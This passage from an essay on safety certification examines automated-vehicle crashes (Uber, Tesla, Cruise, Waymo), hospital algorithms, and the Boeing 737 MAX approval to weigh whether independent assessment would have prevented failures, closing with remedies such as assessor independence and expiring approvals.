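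Other retrospective analyses place more of the blame on management. Appicharla (2026), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, traces the crash to biased decisions at several levels of the organisations involved, and warns that complying with standards may not cover all hazards. Ryan et al. (2024), in *What's my role?*, use the crash to show how to model who was responsible for what. Both analyses draw heavily on the NTSB's report, so they do not independently confirm it.

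### Tesla: a known hazard and no approval

The NTSB criticised Autopilot's design in 2017, before the fatal crashes of 2018 and 2019 described earlier. The third question has a clear answer for those two crashes because the NTSB had already identified the fault.

Existing regulation did not prevent the Autopilot failures. No federal standard required Tesla to keep drivers attentive or restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, and Tesla needed no approval to sell it. NHTSA could have ordered a recall, but it had found no defect in its first investigation. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, but it is voluntary, and its preliminary version was not published until 2019.

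A binding rule on driver attention or on which roads Autopilot could be used on might have prevented the later deaths, though the drivers might have been just as inattentive without Autopilot. In written testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Koopman (2023) said that cars with poor driver monitoring are prone to causing injury and death, and that rules on automated vehicles should include partial automation. Requiring certification only for fully automated systems would not address the problem with Autopilot, which is only partly automated.

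### Cruise: approved before the crash

Cruise's cars needed permits from regulators who had the power to stop them. California's DMV had allowed the cars to drive without anyone inside, and the state's utilities commission approved paid rides about seven weeks before the crash. A week after that approval, a Cruise car failed to yield to a fire truck with its siren on and collided with it. The DMV then limited the number of cars Cruise could operate, as Koopman recounts. This reduced the chances of a crash, but each remaining car would still pull over after hitting someone. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit only after the dragging.

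A requirement for the right evidence seems to have been missing. NHTSA's 2017 guidance already listed post-crash behaviour as one of twelve safety elements, but companies did not have to report on any of them, and the agency did not evaluate the reports it received. The guidance also gave little help on post-crash behaviour. Depending on how severe the crash was, it suggested cutting the car's power or moving the car off the road. Cruise's software tried to move the car off the road, so a company could have followed the guidance and still dragged the pedestrian.

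The whole sequence in San Francisco would have been hard to predict because several unlikely events had to coincide. But Koopman considers the first, a pedestrian thrown into another lane, "quite foreseeable". He also notes that the software had apparently not been trained on images of legs sticking out from under a car, and that training data may well lack such rare events. A checklist of ordinary driving scenes would probably miss a person hidden under the car.

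However, an assessor would not have needed to predict the sequence. Koopman's rule that a car must locate everyone nearby before moving after a crash also covers a cyclist who falls under the bumper, and cases nobody has thought of. The rule would probably have prevented the dragging, though not the first impact. Koopman also argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

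### Waymo: two features that conflicted

The school-bus fault would have been even harder to catch with a checklist. It appeared when a new prediction method brought the rule to stop for school buses into conflict with the rule to avoid blocking buses. An assessor who asked about either rule would have been told that the cars followed it, and before the August 2025 release this would have been largely true of stopping for school buses.

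There is a method designed for such cases, system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2024), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, report that ISO 21448 suggests using it. Applied to the school buses, it might go like this:

1. Name the harm to prevent, such as hitting a child who is getting off a bus.
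2. List the commands the software can give, including "move off".
3. Ask when each command would be dangerous. Moving off is dangerous while the bus has its stop arm out.
4. Ask what could make the software give the command then. One answer is a mistaken belief that the car is blocking the bus.
5. Write a requirement that rules it out, for instance that the car must never move off to make room while the stop arm is out.

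Engineers could have written this requirement years before the new method existed, because the analysis doesn't depend on knowing how the software predicts what a bus will do. The requirement is also very close to the fix Waymo eventually made.

In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo called STPA important for complex systems and said it might be better than traditional methods at spotting dangerous interactions. The company had also developed its own hazard analysis for driving behaviour and made it part of its release process. Waymo did not explain in its recall filing whether engineers analysed this interaction and missed the problem or never examined it. Either way, an assessor who checked only that Waymo had a good method would have been satisfied.

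The main obstacle is the number of possible interactions. Ladkin calls analysing all the interactions between just two safety systems a potential "monster task", so he is fairly forgiving of Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's automatic braking. Ten features with five possible states each have 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) combinations. Engineers have to choose which ones to examine, and they might not have considered a conflict between two features for driving courteously around buses urgent.

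Fixing the software did not remove every cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, eight weeks after the update was complete. The Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. If these preliminary findings hold, the car was right to stop and a person overrode it, so certifying only the software would have missed the problem.

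### The hospital algorithms: did they need FDA review?

Epic's sepsis model probably needed FDA review. The 2016 law described earlier exempts decision-support software only if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations, which is difficult with a proprietary score built from many items in a patient's record. But the FDA didn't issue guidance on sepsis warnings until 2022, so Epic could arguably have read the law differently in 2018.

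A review would have helped only if the reviewers had required the right measurement. In Michigan, Epic's sepsis model looked accurate when measured over the whole hospital stay but was no better than chance before staff suspected sepsis. A company could have submitted the whole-stay figure in good faith. A reviewer who required accuracy to be calculated from scores before treatment, at hospitals that had supplied no training data, would probably have exposed the weakness. The FDA could then have refused authorisation or required Epic to state the lower accuracy. This is inference, since no such review took place.

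The care-management algorithm almost certainly did not need FDA review. The same 2016 law excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility. Its examples include population health management and analysing past claims to predict future use or cost-effectiveness, which is close to what the algorithm did. The study used data from 2013 to 2015, before the law passed, but there is no sign that the FDA was reviewing such tools then either.

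Even a certification scheme that covered the algorithm could have approved it. An assessor who checked whether it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients would have found that it roughly did. The bias appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with health records. A rule that required only a test for bias would have let the developer choose the comparison.

### The six cases compared

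In the table, F marks a finding by official investigators, E marks a published expert judgement, and I marks an inference from the facts or the law. The first, second and fourth questions concern the rules in force at the time. The last column concerns a binding scheme with a competent assessor.

| Case | In scope? | Missing evidence required? | Fault exposed in time? | Power to stop deployment? | Would a binding scheme have prevented it? |
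|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | No (F) | No (F) | Probably (E) | Arizona could suspend tests but had no prior review (F) | Probably, if it covered operators (I) |
| Tesla | No (F) | No (F) | Yes, before the 2018 and 2019 crashes (F) | Only through a recall (I) | Possibly the later crashes (I) |
| Cruise | Yes, through state permits (E) | Apparently not (I) | Probably for the pullover, less likely for the hidden pedestrian (I) | Yes (E) | Probably the dragging, not the first impact (I) |
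| Waymo school buses | Only of voluntary standards, for this update (I) | Only by voluntary standards (I) | Uncertain (I) | Only after release (I) | Doubtful (I) |
| Epic Sepsis Model | Probably (I) | Yes, if the FDA had reviewed it (I) | Probably, with scores from before treatment (I) | Yes, if Epic had applied (I) | Possibly (I) |
| Care-management algorithm | No (I) | No (I) | Only by comparing illness at equal scores (I) | No (I) | Only with a wider scope and the right comparison (I) |

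Of the six cases, only Cruise clearly had an assessor's permission. In the Uber, Tesla and care-management algorithm cases, the system was not subject to any binding scheme that dealt with the fault, so better standards would have made no difference unless they were mandatory.

### Who should assess

Koopman has argued for years that the main gap is the lack of independent assessment. In a slide presentation, Koopman (2023) calls the governance of deployment, meaning who decides when to deploy and on what basis, the most important ethical issue for automated vehicles. He sees strong pressure to deploy aggressively and no independent technical oversight to counter it. Koopman (2024) still lists the absence of required independent oversight among the industry's problems. He has a stake in the argument as the principal author of UL 4600, which requires an independent assessment, but the Tempe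 crash supports it because nobody outside Uber had to agree that one operator was enough.

According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the independent assessor under UL 4600 may be an employee of the company. An employee knows the product and can see confidential data, but may find it hard to delay a launch that the chief executive has promised. British guidance on trials of automated vehicles, which Appicharla describes, offers three routes: an independent review of the safety case for one trial, a review of the company's general process, or self-certification of individual trials once the company has passed a process review. Under the third route, no outsider has to read the safety case for a particular trial.

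An assessor also needs standards and procedures to follow. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* reports that Ensar Becic, who managed the NTSB's investigation in Tempe, said his team kept returning to the question of how to judge a company's risk strategies without them. California's regulators were fully independent of Cruise and could shut it down, yet they did not prevent the dragging.

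### Hindsight

People who know an outcome tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. Appicharla describes this as hindsight bias and adds that observers are often unaware of how much the outcome has influenced them. They may also judge a decision by its result, and so condemn a sound decision that turned out badly by chance. Every judgement in the table is open to this objection. Ladkin, for instance, had read about the crash before he wrote that a hazard analysis would have identified its causes.

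One way to reduce the problem is to look for records from before the failure. Uber clearly knew of the hazard, because its operator training already covered jaywalkers. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and noted that over 70% of pedestrian deaths happen away from intersections and nearly 75% in the dark. His figures come from a study published after the crash, but the pattern was not new. Warnings about relying on the operator go back to at least 1982, the date of some of the research the NTSB cites. Those warnings were available to Tesla too, and by 2017 the NTSB had applied them to Autopilot itself.

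There is much less evidence of earlier warnings in the other cases. Koopman said it was foreseeable that a pedestrian could be thrown into another lane, but he said so after the crash. Waymo had written about dangerous interactions in general, but there seems to be no published warning about this one. For the care-management algorithm, the earlier record even suggests that an assessor might have missed the fault, because the Society of Actuaries had judged similar tools by how well they predicted cost. There is therefore less reason to be confident that an assessor would have caught these faults.

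Listing a hazard would also not have been enough to prevent a failure. A team doing a thorough analysis may identify hundreds of hazards and can't know before an accident which one will cause it, so it starts with the most likely and most severe. A pedestrian crossing between junctions at night would rank near the top of any such list, while a pedestrian trapped after a collision with a different car would rank far lower.

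### Paperwork

Another objection is that certification produces documents instead of safety. Appicharla cites research describing 500-page safety cases, which people must evaluate by hand and can easily misjudge. Uber's case shows that documented safeguards can mean little. The company had a written ban on phones, a disciplinary policy, cameras in the cars, and a drug policy that required tests before employment. These safeguards were reasonable on paper, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the operator in the crash had never taken a drug test for the company.

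Reporting requirements can also distort companies' behaviour. California makes companies report how often their automated driving systems disengage during tests. The NTSB relays the criticism that a developer could lower this rate by letting the software keep driving when it would otherwise hand control to the operator, which could make the tests more dangerous.

The best reply is to make assessors check claims against what happens in practice. An assessor at Uber could have asked for ten randomly chosen recordings. If the operator was on the phone in a fifth of all recordings, the sample would have had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one violation. Koopman (2021) makes a related argument for updating the safety case with results from the road, because some surprises will remain however much a company tests. Monitoring would not have prevented the first Waymo car from passing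 a school bus, but Waymo found the fault that way, when its monitoring caught the first known event, which had led to no citation.

Writing a safety case can also help engineers find gaps in their reasoning. An engineer who has to write down why a car is safe near jaywalkers may notice that there is no answer. This benefit disappears if a consultant writes the document after the design is finished. Uber began work on a safety case after the crash, and Koopman called this an excellent idea in a blog post, *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018). He was less impressed by the rest of Uber's plan, which he read as relying on driving around until failures became rare enough.

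### The cost of delay

The most serious objection to certification is that delay can lead to deaths. If automated cars are safer than human drivers, every month of review leaves people in more dangerous cars. When Waymo announced its school-bus recall, its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus in the Austin incident.

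The numbers can be large. Take the invented rates used earlier, 0.6 injury crashes per million miles for robotaxis and 3 for human drivers. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, covers 18 million miles a month. If those miles replace human driving, the fleet prevents about 43 injury crashes a month, and keeping it off the road for a three-month review would cost about 130. To make up for that over the next three years, the review would have to lower the fleet's rate by

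130 / 648 million miles ≈ 0.2 per million miles,

which is a third of all its injury crashes. Finding the school-bus fault in the earlier example would have lowered the rate by only 0.001.

For a fleet with Waymo's record, this is a strong argument against grounding every car. But it assumes that the safety advantage is known, and before deployment it usually isn't. Koopman objects that people on the road face the risk now in exchange for safety promised later. The argument also applies poorly to the other five cases. Delaying Uber's tests would have put hardly anyone in a more dangerous car, because the test cars replaced little ordinary driving. Cruise had no record comparable to Waymo's. The evidence that Autopilot prevents crashes is hard to interpret, and the evidence that Epic's first model helped patients is weak. The care-management algorithm could have kept running while its developer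 changed the target.

A review also doesn't have to stop the whole fleet. Waymo could have kept its existing software on the road while an assessor examined the August 2025 release. The only loss would then have been any improvement the new version brought. If it would have lowered the rate from 0.62 to 0.60, a three-month wait would have led to about one more injury crash, instead of the 130 from stopping the whole fleet. Restrictions can also be limited to certain places and times. Axios reports that Waymo was asked to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law.

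However, reviewing every release would delay repairs as well as faults. Waymo's safety committee decided on October 30, 2025 to fix the school-bus problem outside the normal release schedule, and the first cars had the new software six days later. With a three-month review, the cars would have kept passing school buses until the end of January. A workable scheme would need a faster route for urgent repairs, perhaps with the affected cars restricted in the meantime. The assessor would then have to accept less evidence that the repair had not introduced a new fault.

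## The record of certified systems

Nobody carried out the reviews that might have stopped Uber's tests or Epic's first sepsis model, so whether those reviews would have worked is a matter of judgement. Airliners need approval before they enter service, so their record provides evidence about reviews that did take place.

### Civil aviation

Flying has become extremely safe under this system. Barnett and Reig Torra of MIT estimated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide from 2018 to 2022, compared with one for every 350,000 from 1968 to 1977. The risk fell 39-fold, even though the later period includes both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

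Aircraft software has a particularly good record. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure of verification. They add that the checks behind this record are quite elementary, mainly code reviews, automated code analysis and testing. These are slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do them.

Certification alone can't explain the improvement, because regulators were already certifying airliners in 1968, when flying was far more dangerous. The rules have become stricter since then, often after investigators had explained a crash. Engines, navigation and pilot training have also improved, and crews now report their own mistakes through confidential schemes. All airlines fly certified aircraft, so there is no uncertified fleet to compare them with.

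Certification includes some of the other protections. Under the rules, no single fault may cause a catastrophe, so manufacturers have to install backup systems. But certifying a car would not give it all of aviation's advantages. Two trained pilots fly an airliner, and its software changes slowly, whereas a driver may use a new assistance system without training, and a carmaker can change that system overnight.

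### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 MAX model in March 2017. In October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

The flight-control software that contributed to both crashes, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional automation, not AI, because it followed rules written by engineers rather than learned from data. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. When a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

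On both flights, the sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare their readings.

This design got through certification because of an assumption about pilots:

1. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and correct it within about four seconds.
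2. On that basis, it rated unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic".
3. A major failure may happen up to about once per 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic one must meet the billion-hour target, and no single fault may cause it.
4. A function whose failure was only "major" could therefore depend on a single sensor.

To see how much depended on the first step, suppose MCAS activates wrongly once per 100,000 flight hours. A fleet of 350 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, would then have about ten false activations a year. Nobody is hurt if crews always correct them, but if crews fail one time in ten, an average of about one airliner crashes each year.

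Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator, but the NTSB found in 2019 that these tests triggered the nose-down movement without simulating the sensor fault behind it. In the real flights, the false sensor reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the pilots had to work out what was wrong amid several alarms. They also had not been told that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

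The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this. It later extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far.

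The FAA relied on Boeing for much of the checking. Under a delegation scheme, Boeing employees examined parts of the design on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. According to the House report, 39% of those who answered a company survey in 2016 said they had experienced undue pressure.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation scheme did not ensure that Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf were independent enough.

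The House committee went further, blaming "regulatory capture" and arguing that the crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the whole regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The majority party's staff wrote its report, but the findings on the FAA's weak oversight match the inspector general's. The broader conclusion is harder to draw from one aircraft, because even a good system will sometimes approve a bad design. The way this approval went wrong is stronger evidence, since the regulator did not understand a safety-critical function and the people checking it worked for the manufacturer.

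The House report also complicates the claim that MCAS met its requirements. Boeing required in its design that MCAS not interfere with piloting the aircraft or recovering from a dive, but in both crashes it did. The software carried out its detailed instructions correctly, but those instructions did not achieve what Boeing intended.

Certification also did not lead to quick action after the first crash. The FAA estimated that, without a fix, the flaw could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot overpower the pilots.

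The same two weaknesses, a wrong assumption about hazards and an assessor who is not independent, could undermine the approval of an AI system. Uber and Tesla also relied on a person to step in quickly. An assessor would also find it harder to identify what an AI system depends on. Anyone who studied the design of MCAS could see that it depended on one sensor, but no diagram would have shown that the animal classifier described earlier depended on snow. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe argues that a hazard analysis must include the operators and institutions around a system, which for the MAX would have meant examining the pilots' workload and the FAA's reliance on Boeing.

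### Tesla under European rules

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, has now gone through both self-certification and approval. Tesla released it in the United States without prior approval, but in Europe the company needed a vehicle authority to approve the system first, and in late 2024 it approached the Dutch authority, RDW.

The Netherlands approved Tesla's FSD Supervised in April 2026 under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, according to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026). RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it tested the system for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads. It also checked how Tesla had collected its data, which included 1.8 million km driven in Europe with the system on, and compared those drives with data from recent Teslas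 without the system.

According to RDW, BMW and Ford had approvals for systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways before Tesla got its own. RDW's account includes no crash rates for these systems.

By December 4, nearly a dozen other countries had also approved Tesla's system. The EU's member states are due to vote on the system on December 15, following a delay reported in Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing 65% of the population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that a rejection would also cancel the national approvals.

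France, an early critic, now says it will vote in favour. Under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla had tightened its driver monitoring, renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, and cut the maximum speed a driver could set from 50% above the speed limit to 10% above it. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed further safety changes as a condition of approval.

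These changes are the clearest evidence that approval can improve a product. Tesla made them within eight months of the Dutch decision because it needed other countries' votes. In the United States, the NTSB criticised Autopilot's attention check in 2017, but Tesla did not recall the cars over it until December 2023. However, RDW had approved the European system before the changes, so the objections of other governments produced them.

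Not all of those governments assessed the system themselves. Slovenia accepted the Dutch approval without testing the system, as The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD* reports. A dozen national approvals may therefore be based on little more evidence than the first one.

### Why the crash rates are hard to compare

RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km (15 million miles) in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents". At the American average, human drivers would cause about 0.16 deaths over that distance, so a record without deaths is almost no evidence of safety. They would also cause 11 or 12 reported injuries, so a record without injuries would be a good sign, but RDW did not define "relevant incident".

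Set against the American record, the Dutch one looks excellent. But the 58 reports of traffic violations in NHTSA's evaluation of Full Self-Driving came from a fleet of 2.88 million cars. At the same number of reports per car, 40,000 cars would produce

58 × 40,000 / 2,880,000 ≈ 0.8 reports,

and the Dutch cars had been using the system for only about two months. A clean Dutch record is therefore what one would expect even if the European system were no safer.

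RDW says that European cars run different software with different functions, so the two systems cannot be compared one to one. Roads, drivers and reporting rules also differ, and RDW withholds some of its evidence as commercially sensitive.

Tesla's own comparisons have had more serious problems. Tesla told Swedish officials that cars using the system travel seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver does. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026) found that Tesla had counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, while the national figure included much milder ones. The average American vehicle is also much older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety features. A letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026) adds that federal data included a separate category for airbag crashes, which Tesla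 could have used. RDW told Reuters that it does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics.

In September, Tesla published a better comparison, between its own cars in five European countries with the system on and with a person driving. Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote* reports 12 collisions with the system and 627 without it. Tesla says this is 4.1 times fewer for the distance driven. Using the same make of car removes much of the problem with older vehicles. Because there were only 12 collisions with the system, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 8, allowing only for chance, so the two groups probably do differ.

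However, as with Autopilot's crash figures, the type of road could explain the difference. Suppose cars have one collision per million km on motorways and four elsewhere, whether the system or a person is driving. If 80% of the distance driven with the system is on motorways, its rate will be 1.6 collisions per million km. If only 20% of manual driving is on motorways, the manual rate will be 3.4. The system would appear about twice as safe without preventing a single collision. Tesla gave separate collision counts for the two kinds of road, but Reuters' report does not include the distances needed to calculate the rates. Drivers may also switch the system off in difficult traffic or bad weather.

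RDW and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) also disagree about the right comparison. RDW says that using the system correctly makes "a positive contribution" to road safety. ETSC (2026) replied in a letter to ministers that independent research has found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. In April, RDW called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, but in June it claimed only that the system was "at least as safe".

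### Who pays the assessor, and who can do the work

Boeing's delegated employees are an extreme case of a common arrangement in which companies have some choice over who assesses their products. Manufacturers usually choose and pay the private bodies that assess medical devices in Europe, and a carmaker can choose which national authority to approach. An assessor known for refusing products may lose customers to a more lenient one.

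The best evidence of how assessors behave when hired by the companies they assess comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring emissions is simpler than judging a safety case, so the effect might not carry over in full, but judgements are also easier to bias than measurements.

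Regulators delegate partly because they lack staff. The people who understand a new design best usually work for the company that made it. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources two years after the second crash. RDW issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and components, so it can give very few of them the 18 months it spent on Tesla's system.

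There is also pressure to approve systems. The House committee described production pressure at Boeing, which was competing for sales. In Europe, many Tesla owners have written to regulators to urge quick approval, often citing the company's misleading statistics. The regulators may still decide on the evidence, but outsiders have trouble checking whether they do. ETSC objects in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that the member states vote behind closed doors, with no formal opportunity for others to comment.

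### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to make delegated assessors more independent. After the MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2021). Under the act, the FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it at large manufacturers, and managers who improperly pressure them face penalties. There is no good measure yet of whether this has improved approvals. The Gujarat experiment suggests that changing who selects and pays the assessors would do more, but a regulator would then need qualified people from outside the industry.

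ETSC (2026) proposes independent investigation of crashes involving driver assistance, as in aviation. In June 2026, the NTSB began investigating a crash in which a Tesla, reportedly driving itself, hit a house in Texas and killed a woman. ETSC asks who would investigate such a crash in Europe, which has no equivalent of the NTSB. The NTSB's work on Tempe and Autopilot shows how much such investigators can find out. But Tesla could leave the board's recommendations unanswered for years, so investigators also need a regulator willing to act on their findings.

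Incident reports can expose a fault before anyone dies, if they are complete. The day before the crash in the Java Sea, a different crew had the same MCAS problem on the same aircraft. They switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's written report left out the stall warning and the procedure they had used, and the aircraft flew again the next morning. RDW has temporarily increased mandatory reporting on Tesla's system from once a year to once a month. Monthly reports will reveal a frequent fault sooner, but they may miss faults that drivers correct in time.

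Regulators could also let approvals lapse unless the manufacturer supplies new evidence. The MAX shows the risk of letting old approvals stand. It was the 13th model of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and under the rule for modified designs, Boeing did not have to bring every part up to current standards. The FAA granted it an exception from a newer requirement for cockpit alerts, and confusing alerts later contributed to the crashes. The inspector general recommended updating the rule for modified designs, and the inspector general's website still lists the recommendation as open.

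Expiry dates suit AI systems particularly well because most of the evidence comes after approval. Within about two months, Dutch drivers had covered 13 times the distance of the European test data that RDW used to approve Tesla's system. The EU's AI Act already limits certificates from notified bodies to four or five years, depending on the type of system, but driving software can change completely in that time. No study seems to have compared approvals that expire with approvals that don't. Expiry would at least require the manufacturer to show that the system is still safe, instead of leaving the regulator to prove that it isn't. A regulator may still find it hard to refuse a renewal once tens of thousands of people have paid for the product and use it every day.
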